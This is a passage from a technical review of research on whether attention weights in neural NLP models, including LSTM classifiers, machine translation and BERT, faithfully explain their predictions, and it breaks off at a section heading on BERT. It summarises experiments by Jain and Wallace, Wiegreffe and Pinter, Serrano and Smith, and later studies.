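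In *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015) trained neural networks to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. Accuracy rose from 80.9% without attention to 83.5% with a separate set of attention weights for each word of the second sentence. They presented the attention maps as showing that the network reasons about pairs of words and phrases. In their examples, the maps link "trashcan" with "garbage can" and "snow" with "outside". They reported hand-picking these examples from ten random samples for each model.

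They also warned readers to interpret the weights with care, because the network's last step combines two things:

$$h^* = \tanh(W^p r + W^x h_N)$$

Here r is the attention-weighted sum over the first sentence, and $h_N$ is the final hidden state after the network has read both sentences. Information can reach the answer through $h_N$ without passing through the attention weights. When the two sentences were unrelated, the weights fell on function words, and Rocktäschel and colleagues thought $h_N$ probably dominated. $h_N$ may also matter in other cases, since a network with no attention at all was only 2.6 points worse.

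In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) made about a million reading comprehension questions from news stories. They took bullet points from the summaries that accompany articles and replaced one name in each with a blank. They also replaced all names with shuffled markers such as "ent23" so that models could not answer from general knowledge. They wrote that attention let them visualise the network's "inference process".

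The main text of Hermann and colleagues' paper shows two attention maps, chosen because the articles were short. The network answered both questions correctly. One question asks for the name of a "deceased sailor", and the article says that a man "was killed" and that "he was identified" as ent23. Hermann and colleagues argued that a confident answer requires connecting "killed" with "deceased" and working out who "he" is. They added that the network also used rough cues, such as how close the question's words were to a candidate name. An appendix shows more successes and some failures. For one failure, they suggested that the network had perhaps picked up the word "claims" next to the wrong name.

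Unlike the other teams, they included a control for the weights, a version of the network in which all the weights are equal:

| method | CNN | Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| most frequent name that is not in the question | 39.3% | 32.8% |
| attention with equal weights | 39.4% | 34.4% |
| LSTM without attention | 57.0% | 62.2% |
| attention with learned weights | 63.0% | 69.0% |

With equal weights, the network did little better than a rule that counts names. The learned weights therefore matter for this network's accuracy, and nobody had shown as much for captions or entailment. But the control doesn't show that the shaded words account for a particular answer. Hermann and colleagues pointed out that the vector at each word also contains information from distant parts of the article.

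The task also probably doesn't require much inference. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) reached 73.6% and 76.6% with simple systems, and they believed these scores were close to the highest possible. An attention map that seems to show a chain of reasoning may therefore come from a network that only matches words.

### From aligned words to reasons

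In translation, every output word has its own row of weights, which anyone who knows both languages can check. A document classifier outputs a single label, such as "computers" or "unfavourable", and usually has one set of weights for the whole text. No word in the text translates the label, so the map can't be read as an alignment, and the natural alternative is to read the shaded words as the reasons for the label.

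The best-known early classifier of this kind was the hierarchical attention network, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2016. It assigns weights to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences in the document. According to *Pruning and Sparsemax Methods for Hierarchical Attention Networks* (2020), it beat all earlier methods on six collections of reviews and questions. *An Introductory Survey on Attention Mechanisms in NLP Problems* (2018) illustrates the intuition behind it with phrases like "web browser", which are good clues that a document is about computers.

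By 2017 researchers were stating this intuition as fact. According to *"Attention" for Detecting Unreliable News in the Information Age* (2017), the maps of Yang and colleagues' network show that it weights words and sentences by their importance to the classification. The paper adds that this gives insight into how the network decides, whereas other methods are black boxes. However, a map shows only the weights, not whether the heavily weighted words were important to the classification.

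In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) trained a network on 47,724 hospital discharge summaries to assign diagnosis and procedure codes. The network used separate attention weights for each of the almost 9,000 codes in the data. Of its eight most confident codes for a patient, 71% were correct on average, compared with 58% for a similar network without attention. The researchers argued that a system supporting medical decisions should be able to explain each code, and they offered the most heavily weighted snippets of text as the explanations.

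This network is unusually well suited to such a reading. For each code, it computes a weighted sum v of vectors $h_n$, each of which represents only ten consecutive words rather than the whole document. It then takes the dot product of v with a vector β learned for that code, adds a constant, and turns the result into a probability. The dot product splits up exactly:

$$\beta \cdot v = \sum_n \alpha_n\,(\beta \cdot h_n)$$

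Each snippet's contribution to the score is therefore its weight $\alpha_n$ multiplied by the dot product $\beta \cdot h_n$, but the map shows only the weight. If one snippet has a weight of 0.6 and a dot product of 0.5, it contributes 0.3. Another with a weight of 0.2 and a dot product of 4 contributes 0.8, although the first is shaded three times as heavily. If the dot product is negative, even a heavily shaded snippet lowers the code's score. Training adjusts the weights and β together, so large weights should often go with large contributions, but this is not guaranteed.

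Mullenbach and colleagues also asked a physician to rate the snippets that four systems chose as explanations. The physician marked each snippet as informative, highly informative or neither, without knowing which system had chosen it. The systems were the attention network, a network without attention, a logistic regression on single words, and a method based on cosine similarity. The researchers concluded that attention identifies meaningful explanations.

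The three printed examples are mixed. The physician rated the attention network's passage about a mucus plug "highly informative". For an aneurysm, the network and the logistic regression selected the same passage, which the physician rated informative. For systolic heart failure, the network selected a passage about leaking heart valves, which the physician rated neither informative nor highly informative. The logistic regression selected text containing the words "systolic dysfunction", which the physician rated highly informative.

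A blind rating is much better evidence than hand-picked pictures, but like any survey of readers, it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The cosine method could have earned top ratings even though the paper doesn't test it on predicting codes. Explanations remained a weak point in this field. Kim and Deng (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*, found that the best coding system predicted codes more accurately than professional coders but still needed them to work with it.

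The statement most often associated with this reading of attention is Li, Monroe and Jurafsky's claim, in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Jain and Wallace quoted these words in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) as a summary of the common view in NLP. They left out the end of the sentence, which limits the claim to tasks like translation and summarisation, where the model aligns inputs with outputs.

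Li and colleagues studied sentiment classification of film reviews by intervening on the input rather than using attention. They erased one word at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct label changed. In a negative review that called a film flat but praised one "revelatory" performance, erasing "revelatory" made the correct label more likely.

Jain and Wallace had the impression that translation researchers, who used attention the most, rarely emphasised interpretability. If so, researchers made the strongest claims about attention maps for tasks that had no alignment to check the maps against. Jain and Wallace listed the papers on captions and medical codes among those that claimed interpretability. They also acknowledged that one of them had made such a claim himself.

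### Why the maps were convincing

There were good reasons to take the maps seriously. The network multiplies its vectors by the attention weights, so a vector with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to the weighted sum. Someone who explains a network by fitting a second, simpler model to it has to show that the two work alike, but this isn't necessary with attention weights because they are part of the network's own computation. The weights also sum to 1, so readers can treat them as shares without choosing a scale.

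The maps also often agreed with human judgment. Bahdanau and colleagues' network was not given word pairs such as "zone" and "Area", and it would be a strange coincidence if its weights matched so many of them while having nothing to do with the translation. These matches, together with the drop from 63.0% to 39.4% with equal weights, are good evidence that attention tends to pick out useful positions. Using a map to explain a particular output requires more evidence, because the vectors mix information from several words and may not be the only route to the output.

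### Attention compared with word alignment

Translation was the one task with an independent standard, and in 2017 two teams used it. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention weights with the alignments produced by fast-align, a traditional alignment program. They measured how often the source word with the largest weight was the aligned one, and how much of the total weight fell on aligned words:

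| translation | largest weight on the aligned word | share of weight on aligned words |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |

In five of the six systems, the attention weights agreed fairly well with the word alignments from fast-align, which makes mistakes of its own. In the German-to-English example that Koehn and Knowles printed, nearly all the weights were off by one word, although the system translated well. They called this case an outlier, but they had seen equally large mismatches with other training data and knew of no intuitive explanation.

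The hidden states may have shifted the information, since each one blends a word with its neighbours. If training stored the information needed to translate each word in its neighbour's state, the attention weights would have to fall on the neighbour. A person who read the weights as pointing to words would then be misled, even though the network was using the right states.

*What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (Ghader and Monz, 2017) compared attention with human alignments for 508 German–English sentence pairs. It treated the source word with the largest attention weight as the aligned word and computed the alignment error rate, which is 0 for perfect agreement. The rate was 0.60 for a simple form of attention, 0.37 for a form that also takes earlier attention into account, and 0.31 for GIZA++, a traditional alignment program. Of the two attention systems,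 the one with the lower error rate also translated better, with a BLEU score of 27.18 compared with 23.85, which might suggest that attention should match alignment as closely as possible.

The results for different kinds of words complicate this. In the better system, 54% of the attention weight fell on aligned words overall, but the share was 73% for numbers, 68% for nouns, 49% for verbs and 36% for particles. People had linked each verb to only 1.2 source words on average, yet the system predicted verbs better than nouns. When it produced a verb, much of the remaining weight went to adverbs, auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects, which can all help it choose the right form. Ghader and Monz concluded that translating verbs requires this context, and that forcing attention to follow alignments would discard useful information.

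That explanation is plausible, but they didn't change any attention weights to test it. Verbs may be easier to predict because they include common words such as "will". Another 14% of the remaining weight for verbs went to punctuation, which is harder to explain as helpful context. Their network processed each sentence only from left to right, so its state at the final full stop depended on the whole sentence. Weight on the full stop could therefore reflect almost anything in the sentence.

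Poor alignment is therefore not proof that attention is a bad explanation. If a network uses the subject to choose a verb, a faithful map should shade the subject. The title of a later paper on transformers, listed in the tutorial *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022), states that attention weights are bad at matching words but still account for most of what a translation model predicts.

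The off-by-one result is a more serious problem for maps of classifiers, which lack the reference alignments that made the mismatch obvious in translation. If a review classifier's weights were shifted in the same way, a map of "what a waste of time" might shade "of" instead of "waste", and a reader could not tell whether the map was shifted or the classifier was relying on an odd word.

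## The 2019 tests of attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace printed a negative film review twice on the first page of their paper. The first copy shows the attention weights of a trained classifier, with the word "waste" shaded in "what a waste of time". For the second copy, they moved the weights to other words, mainly "was". The classifier gave the review a 1% probability of being positive with either set of weights. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a map that shades either of them is misleading.

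Two more papers from the same year analyzed trained classifiers in similar ways. Most of the measurements in the three papers are consistent, but the papers differ on what an explanation has to do. Much of the later research addresses that difference.

### Two requirements for a faithful map

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights are faithful, high weights should fall on words that are also important by other measures, and moving the weights to other words should change the output.

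Their main model was an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, followed by one attention layer, much like the film-review classifier described earlier. They trained it on seven classification tasks, including film reviews, news articles, posts about hockey or baseball, and hospital discharge summaries of patients with and without diabetes. They also trained it on the CNN reading questions of Hermann and colleagues, on short artificial stories with questions (bAbI), and on pairs of sentences in which the first may or may not imply the second (SNLI). For comparison, they trained a version without the LSTM, called the averaging encoder, in which each hidden state depends on a single word.

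"Attention is not Explanation" measured a word's importance in two ways. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in the output when the word is deleted. The paper then compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by each measure, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, and a τ of 0.1 means they agree on 55%, where chance gives 50%.

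These are some of the average correlations with attention. A range covers the different labels.

| data | LSTM, gradient | averaging encoder, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford film sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| business or world news (AG News) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
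| diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| acute or chronic anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

Attention agrees only modestly with either measure in the LSTM but fairly well in the averaging encoder, so the problem seems to lie in the LSTM rather than in attention itself. Jain and Wallace suspected the cause was that an LSTM mixes information from many words into each hidden state.

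Jain and Wallace acknowledged a weakness in using Kendall's τ here. A long review contains many words that hardly matter, and their order is close to arbitrary, so they could lower the correlation even if the most important words matched. But the same noise should also have lowered the correlation between the gradient and leave-one-out rankings, and those two generally agreed better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. The noise should also have affected the averaging encoder. It is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although attention may still agree with the other measures about the top few words.

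### Shuffled and adversarial weights

To test the second requirement, they froze the trained network and its hidden states and replaced only the attention weights. First they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output, which was 0.006 for the film review. In many texts across the datasets, one word had a large weight, yet shuffling made almost no difference to the output.

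Shuffling is a blunt test, so they also searched for the most different weights that would leave the output nearly the same. Write α for the original weights, α̃ for the alternative ones, and ŷ(α) for the output with weights α. In the simplest case, with one alternative, the search is

$$\text{maximise } \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}(\hat{y}(\tilde\alpha),\, \hat{y}(\alpha)) \le \epsilon$$

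The total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute changes in the labels' probabilities. With two labels, it equals the absolute change in either label's probability. Jain and Wallace set ε to 0.01 for classification, which allows a change of one percentage point, and to 0.05 for question answering, which has many more possible answers. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two sets of weights are. It is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, when no word has weight in both.

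For many texts, the search found alternative attention weights whose divergence from the originals was close to 0.69. Attention was somewhat harder to manipulate in texts where one word had a very large weight, but the trend was weak.

The clearest exception was the diabetes task. When the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the attention weights often changed the prediction a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same output. Such weights were easy to find when the network predicted no diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few telltale words indicate the disease, and that the network stops predicting diabetes when it gives them too little weight. If so, an attention map is more trustworthy for a label that depends on a few specific words than for one that depends on their absence.

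### Why moving the weights can change so little

An LSTM can make the attention weights nearly irrelevant. Suppose the text is "what a waste", each hidden state is a single number, and the probability of a favourable label is σ(2s), where s is the weighted sum of the hidden states and σ maps its input to the range from 0 to 1, as before.

| word | original weight | swapped weight | state from an LSTM | state without context |
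|---|---|---|---|---|
| what | 0.05 | 0.05 | −1.9 | 0 |
| a | 0.05 | 0.90 | −2.0 | 0 |
| waste | 0.90 | 0.05 | −2.1 | −2.1 |

The LSTM reads in both directions, so the states at "what" and "a" already reflect "waste". With the original weights, the sum is −2.085 and the probability is 1.5%. Swapping the weights of "a" and "waste" changes the sum to −2.0 and the probability to 1.8%. The JSD between the two sets of weights is 0.46, so the map looks very different, but the output changes by only about 0.003, which is within the limit of 0.01.

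Without context, the same swap raises the probability from 2% to 45%, because only the state at "waste" contains any information. In general, swapping the weights of positions i and j changes the sum by

$$(\alpha_j - \alpha_i)(h_i - h_j)$$

which is small whenever the two hidden states are similar, however far apart the weights are. This accounts for both the fragile maps of the LSTM and the sturdier ones of the averaging encoder.

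It also shows that the swap can't establish that the original map was wrong, since the classifier in the example did decide on the basis of "waste", as that map indicated. But the weights could have fallen on other words, and a reader who sees only the map can't tell whether they fell on the word the classifier relied on.

### Erasing the highest weight

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently ran a test that changed the weights less drastically. They set one weight to zero and divided the others by their new total so that they again summed to 1. In the earlier review "hardly a masterpiece", the weights were 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. Erasing "masterpiece" leaves 0.731 for "hardly" and 0.269 for "a", and the weighted sum becomes (−0.73, 0.27). The first number is still negative, so the label doesn't change even though "masterpiece" had two thirds of the weight.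 Without rescaling, the sum would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never occurred in training, and that might have caused any change in the output.

They tested hierarchical attention networks, which attend to words and then to sentences, on four collections with five or ten labels each: Yahoo questions sorted by topic, and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews sorted by rating. They compared the effect of erasing the highest-weighted sentence to that of erasing a random one. The results gave attention some support, because erasing the highest-weighted sentence nearly always changed the output probabilities more, and when it didn't, the two weights were usually close.

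But the effects were mostly small. In 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the collection, neither erasure changed the predicted label. On the Yahoo questions, erasing only the top sentence changed the label in 8.7% of cases, and erasing only the random one did so in 1.3%. The average document had between 4 and 16 sentences, so one might expect erasing the most heavily weighted one to change the label more often. As a partial explanation, Serrano and Smith suggest that a document often contains several sentences that would each be enough to predict its label.

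So they next erased several items together. A good ranking should put the items that the decision depends on at the top, so they removed items from the top down until the label changed and counted how many they had removed. Finding the smallest set would mean trying every combination, which is far too slow. Instead they compared attention with three other rankings: random, by gradient, and by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight. The gradient here is the rate at which the probability of the predicted label rises with an item's attention weight.

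Ranking by attention usually beat random ranking but often lost to ranking by gradient. In ten of the 16 models whose hidden states included some context, the gradient ranking gave a smaller set to remove before the label changed than the attention ranking did for more than half of the documents. In all 16, the gradient ranking gave the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models that attend directly to hundreds of words, the label often changed only after a large share of the text was removed, whichever ranking was used, and that is too much for a person to take in as an explanation.

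The comparison somewhat favours the gradient. An attention weight has no sign, so an item with a high weight may be evidence against the predicted label, in which case removing it strengthens the prediction. The gradient ranking puts such items last. Serrano and Smith noted that attention might do better if importance were defined more loosely, as influence towards any label.

Serrano and Smith's test was less demanding than Jain and Wallace's. Jain and Wallace asked whether the weights explain how the words of a text lead to the output. Serrano and Smith asked only whether the weights rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, regardless of what those inputs represent. They called this the lowest standard of interpretability that attention could be expected to meet. A network could pass their test and still produce misleading attention maps if the important hidden states mixed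 information from many words.

Serrano and Smith's results agree with Jain and Wallace's that attention is a less reliable explanation when the encoder mixes context into each word's hidden state. When each hidden state could reflect only two neighbours on either side, the predicted label changed after fewer attention weights were removed than with a recurrent network. With no context at all, it changed after far fewer removals, and attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient or better. Serrano and Smith linked this effect of context to the off-by-one alignments that Koehn and Knowles had found in machine translation.

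Later attempts to make attention weights more faithful support the same diagnosis. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) report in their survey, *Is Attention Explanation?*, that two teams in 2020 changed the training of LSTMs, one to make the hidden states more different from each other and the other to keep each state closer to its own word. Both teams reported more faithful attention weights. But a 2021 study found that making the weights sparse, so that most are near zero, weakened the agreement between attention and other explanation methods.

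### The reply

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) objected to how Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights. Wiegreffe had a stake in the question, having worked with Mullenbach on the system for medical codes.

Their first objection is that attention is "not a primitive". The weights come from a component trained together with the rest of the network, so one can't vary them independently. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from this component and chosen new ones separately for each text. They had not shown that any trained network would produce such weights, and had conceded that the weights might be unlikely given the network's own attention component.

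The second objection is that attention provides one explanation of a prediction but not the only one, or that "existence does not entail exclusivity". The network reduces an average IMDB review of 179 words to one number, so many different weightings are bound to give nearly the same number. Finding another weighting that does so doesn't prove the original one wrong.

The first objection is right that weights the network would never produce are not an equally good account of its decision. But the experiment still shows that the output hardly depended on where the weights fell, even if the alternative weights were unnatural. Researchers accept ablation as a test of what the output depends on, although it also puts a network into unusual states.

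Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed tests of their own. The simplest was to train the network with all weights equal, as Hermann and colleagues had done. These are the F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, and have a maximum of 1:

| data | learned weights | equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
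| anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Stanford film sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On the last three datasets, learned attention makes almost no difference. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news datasets, since a network that doesn't need attention is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. The point is fair, but it also limits the use of attention maps, because anyone who draws one for a news classifier would have to train a second network to find out whether the first needed its attention weights.

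Next they trained the same network eight times from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary with the starting point alone. The weights varied surprisingly little on the film sentences but a great deal for patients without diabetes. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive.

They also trained an adversary properly. Instead of changing the weights of a finished network, they trained a whole new network to imitate the original's outputs while attending to different words. For each text, training minimises

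$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_{\text{new}},\, \hat{y}_{\text{old}}) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \alpha_{\text{old}})$$

where KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and λ sets how strongly the new network is pushed to attend elsewhere. Such networks exist. On IMDB one had an average JSD of 0.405 from the original, changed the predicted probabilities by only 1.4 percentage points on average, and scored 0.906. For the same change in output, though, this method couldn't move the weights nearly as far as Jain and Wallace's search had. The film sentences were the exception, with weights that could move almost anywhere at no cost.

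The last test asked whether attention weights are useful outside the network that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simpler classifier that looks at each word by itself and combines the words using weights supplied from outside. The F1 scores were:

| source of the weights | diabetes | anaemia | Stanford film sentences | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
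| learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier performed better with the original LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversarial weights mostly hurt its performance. On the anaemia dataset, however, they worked as well as the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed this partly to the dataset's large majority of positive cases and partly to the adversarial weights being closer to the originals. They took these results as evidence that ordinary attention learns something real about which words matter.

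That conclusion seems right, and the experiment is the best evidence in the exchange that attention weights aren't arbitrary. But it also shows that a recurrent network can classify reviews well while its attention falls on words that are little use by themselves. On IMDB, the adversarial LSTM scored 0.905 on its own, as good as the original, although its weights scored only 0.700 as guides. Ordinary training produces better weights than that, at least on these datasets, but nothing in the network's design guarantees it.

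The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's correlation experiments convincing and did not re-examine them. They also confirmed that adversarial weights exist for LSTMs on some classification tasks, and wrote that this should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful account of how a network gets from words to a label. Jain and Wallace had warned that gradients aren't the ground truth, that several explanations of one prediction may be valid, and that their results might not carry over to other kinds of attention or to tasks such as translation.

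### Whether an explanation has to be unique

If a text contains two sentences, either of which would be enough for the label, a map that shades only one of them is incomplete but true. Jain and Wallace allowed for this case, although they thought the model should highlight both sentences. In "what a waste", the weight can move from "waste" to "a" because the LSTM has copied the evidence to the neighbouring position, and a map that shades "a" is then misleading. Shuffling the weights gives the same result in both cases, so the test can't distinguish incomplete maps from misleading ones.

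Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argued that the whole problem is mostly confined to classifying single texts. They replaced the learned weights with equal ones, either from the start of training or only when testing a finished network. Accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| task | learned weights | equal from the start | equal only in testing |
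|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 90.7% | −0.8 | −6.3 |
| AG News | 96.4% | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.7% | −41.8 | −42.9 |
| sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 61.1% | −26.6 | −28.7 |
| CNN questions | 63.4% | −30.8 | −55.9 |
| bAbI, one supporting sentence | 96.1% | −44.4 | −63.4 |

Equal attention weights also made translation worse. One system's BLEU score fell from 31.3 to 20.9 when the weights were equal from the start of training, and to 1.9 when they were equal only in testing.

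Vashishth and colleagues argued that in a single-text classifier, a word's attention score depends only on its own hidden state and a vector that stays the same for every text. Attention then works like the gates of an LSTM, letting more of some states through than others. In tasks with two texts, the score also depends on the other text, such as the question. They concluded that attention weights reflect the network's reasoning in two-text tasks but not in single-text ones.

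The contrast in the table is real, but it doesn't show that the most heavily weighted words are the reason for the answer. In the networks they describe for pairs of texts, the classifier receives only the weighted sum over the first text, and the second text influences that sum only through the weights. Making the weights equal therefore removes all information about the second text. On SNLI, which has three possible labels, this reduced accuracy to 33.9%, which is what guessing would give. Jain and Wallace's correlations are mixed on whether heavily weighted words explain the answer. Attention agreed better with leave-one-out scores on SNLI (0.43–0.44) than on film reviews (0.30–0.34), but its agreement with gradients was about the same on both tasks. On the CNN questions, it agreed less with both measures.

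In a second experiment, Vashishth and colleagues tested the maps more directly. They showed annotators 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled ones, and asked whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction. On the bAbI stories, annotators judged the words relevant in 98.5% of the original examples, and shuffling cut the network's accuracy from 98% to 24%. On the IMDB film reviews, they judged the words relevant in 84% of the original examples, but shuffling lowered accuracy only from 91% to 84%. The maps of film reviews therefore looked sensible even though the network's accuracy depended little on the weights they showed.

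Researchers who still use attention maps for classification usually rely on the argument that an explanation need not be unique. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a system that predicts which laws apply to a court case and presents the most heavily weighted sentences as its explanation. The paper repeats Wiegreffe and Pinter's distinction between "an explanation" and "the explanation", but supports its claim by removing those sentences and checking whether the predictions change. This test is close to Serrano and Smith's, and it makes the argument about uniqueness less important because a sentence mattered if removing it changes the prediction, however many other explanations exist.

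### What to compare attention with

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted gradients and leave-one-out scores as a fair standard, but others have not. Bibal and colleagues report that Neely and others compared attention with five established explanation methods in 2021 and found only slight agreement between any of them. If the methods disagree this much, a low correlation between attention and one of them is weak evidence against attention as an explanation. Neely and others concluded that researchers should stop using agreement between methods as a test.

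This weakens the correlation results but doesn't refute them. A leave-one-out score may not be the true importance of a word, but it does measure how much deleting the word changes the output. A τ of 0.3 between attention and that score means that the shading in an attention map is a poor guide to the effect of deletion, though many readers of these maps assume otherwise.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, replaced the experiments with algebra. They studied a classifier with one attention layer, simple enough to allow explicit formulas for what several explanation methods would return. With a single head its output is

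$$f = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(w \cdot v_t)$$

where $v_t$ is the transformed vector of the word at position t and w is the classifier's last layer. As with the maps for medical codes, an attention map shows $\alpha_t$ but not the part in brackets, which can be zero or negative.

LIME, a widely used alternative, deletes random sets of words many times and fits a simple linear model to the results. Lopardo and colleagues proved that for long texts in which no word is repeated, its score for a word is approximately

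$$\tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t\,(w \cdot v_t) - \alpha'_t\,(w \cdot v'_t)\right)$$

where the symbols with a prime belong to the placeholder that LIME puts in the word's position. This is one and a half times the difference between the word's contribution and the placeholder's. It includes both of the factors that attention leaves out, but also depends on the choice of placeholder.

The gradient has two parts, because changing a word's vector changes both what the word contributes at its current attention weight and the weight itself. Jain and Wallace held the weights fixed when they computed gradients, so their measure left out the second part. Their leave-one-out scores don't have this limitation and gave similar results.

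In one example, a sentiment classifier gave its highest attention weight to "popular", but neither LIME nor any of the gradient methods ranked that word first. Lopardo and colleagues concluded that LIME and gradient methods capture more than attention weights alone. This is hard to dispute for their classifier, because the formulas show exactly what the weights omit. Networks with many layers have no such simple formulas, and Lopardo and colleagues say the results may not carry over to them directly.

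In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) used a standard that suits attention better. On most of Jain and Wallace's datasets, they measured the mutual information between hidden states and the output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In LSTMs with Bahdanau-style attention, states with higher weights generally had more information about the output, though the order of the weights meant little when they were nearly equal.

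This result is encouraging but limited in scope. Like Serrano and Smith, Wen and colleagues tested hidden states rather than words. They also grouped the states by rank across a whole dataset, so the result doesn't show that the attention map for any single text is reliable. And mutual information, like a probe, can't show that the network used a state.

Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, sees the same pattern in research on explaining image classifiers and graph neural networks. A method first looks good in simple demonstrations, then a stricter test casts doubt on it, and then the tests themselves turn out to disagree. She concludes that attention comes with no guarantees when applied to a new task. Some researchers now avoid the problem. *PLEX* (2025), which presents a method for explaining text classifiers, cites the evidence against attention weights and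 trains a separate network to score the words.

### Whether plausibility is enough

Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that some researchers define an explanation as any plausible account of a decision, faithful or not. By that definition, it doesn't matter whether other attention weights would give the same output, and the right test is to ask people whether the explanation is plausible. Jain and Wallace did not run such a test because they were interested only in faithfulness.

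By that test the results are mixed. Bibal and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Sen and others that asked people to highlight the words that mattered for classifying a text. People agreed about 70% of the time, and the attention of bidirectional recurrent networks matched their choices fairly well, especially on the words people agreed about. Another 2020 study found that LSTMs trained on several datasets gave much of their attention to punctuation, which few people would find convincing as an explanation.

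Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, showed 180 students an image classifier's predictions for photographs of birds. Some also saw heat maps of the regions that mattered. These students were not significantly better at predicting when the classifier would be right or wrong than students who saw no explanation, but students given explanations based on concepts or on what would change the prediction were. Despite the paper's title, the heat maps came from methods such as LIME and various uses of gradients, not from attention weights, and the experiment involved no text. If anything, the results count against the methods that others have recommended as replacements for attention.

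*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) tested attention weights on text with people who would use them. Five medical experts each sorted 200 research abstracts by type of study, with help from a transformer that was right about 97% of the time. The program highlighted words according to the attention weights in its last layer, averaged over the heads. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts rated the highlighted words around 2 on average and the program's stated probability above 4.

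The ratings also depended on how the program drew the weights. For systematic reviews, coloured backgrounds scored 2.58 and bars under the words scored 1.75, although bars are easier to read precisely. The drawing style doesn't affect how faithful the weights are, so ratings of this kind can't measure faithfulness. The study used only five experts and one network, so it can't settle how useful attention maps are in general, but it gives little support for showing them for their plausibility alone.

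A more serious reason not to settle for plausibility is that researchers have trained models whose attention maps hide the words they rely on. People who saw these maps wrongly believed that the models were unbiased. Someone checking a system for discrimination would be worse off with such a convincing map than with no map. By 2026, work on sensitive uses of text classifiers starts from this danger. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that an unfaithful explanation can make a biased legal decision look principled. It tests explanations by masking the words they mark as important and measuring how much the prediction changes.

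## Reading the attention heads of BERT and later transformers

The dispute over classifiers was about which words caused a particular prediction. With BERT, researchers began to ask what each attention head does across many sentences, because even the smaller version of the model has 144 heads, and a map of any one of them can account for very little of an output. One head might regularly link verbs to their objects, for example, and another might link each word to the one before it.

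In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) made this change explicit. They wanted to know what BERT had learned about language, and they counted a head that matches a grammatical relation as an important finding even if the model doesn't always use it in later tasks. Jain and Wallace's experiments don't undermine that claim, but it is a weaker claim, about what information the network contains.

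### Heads that match grammatical relations

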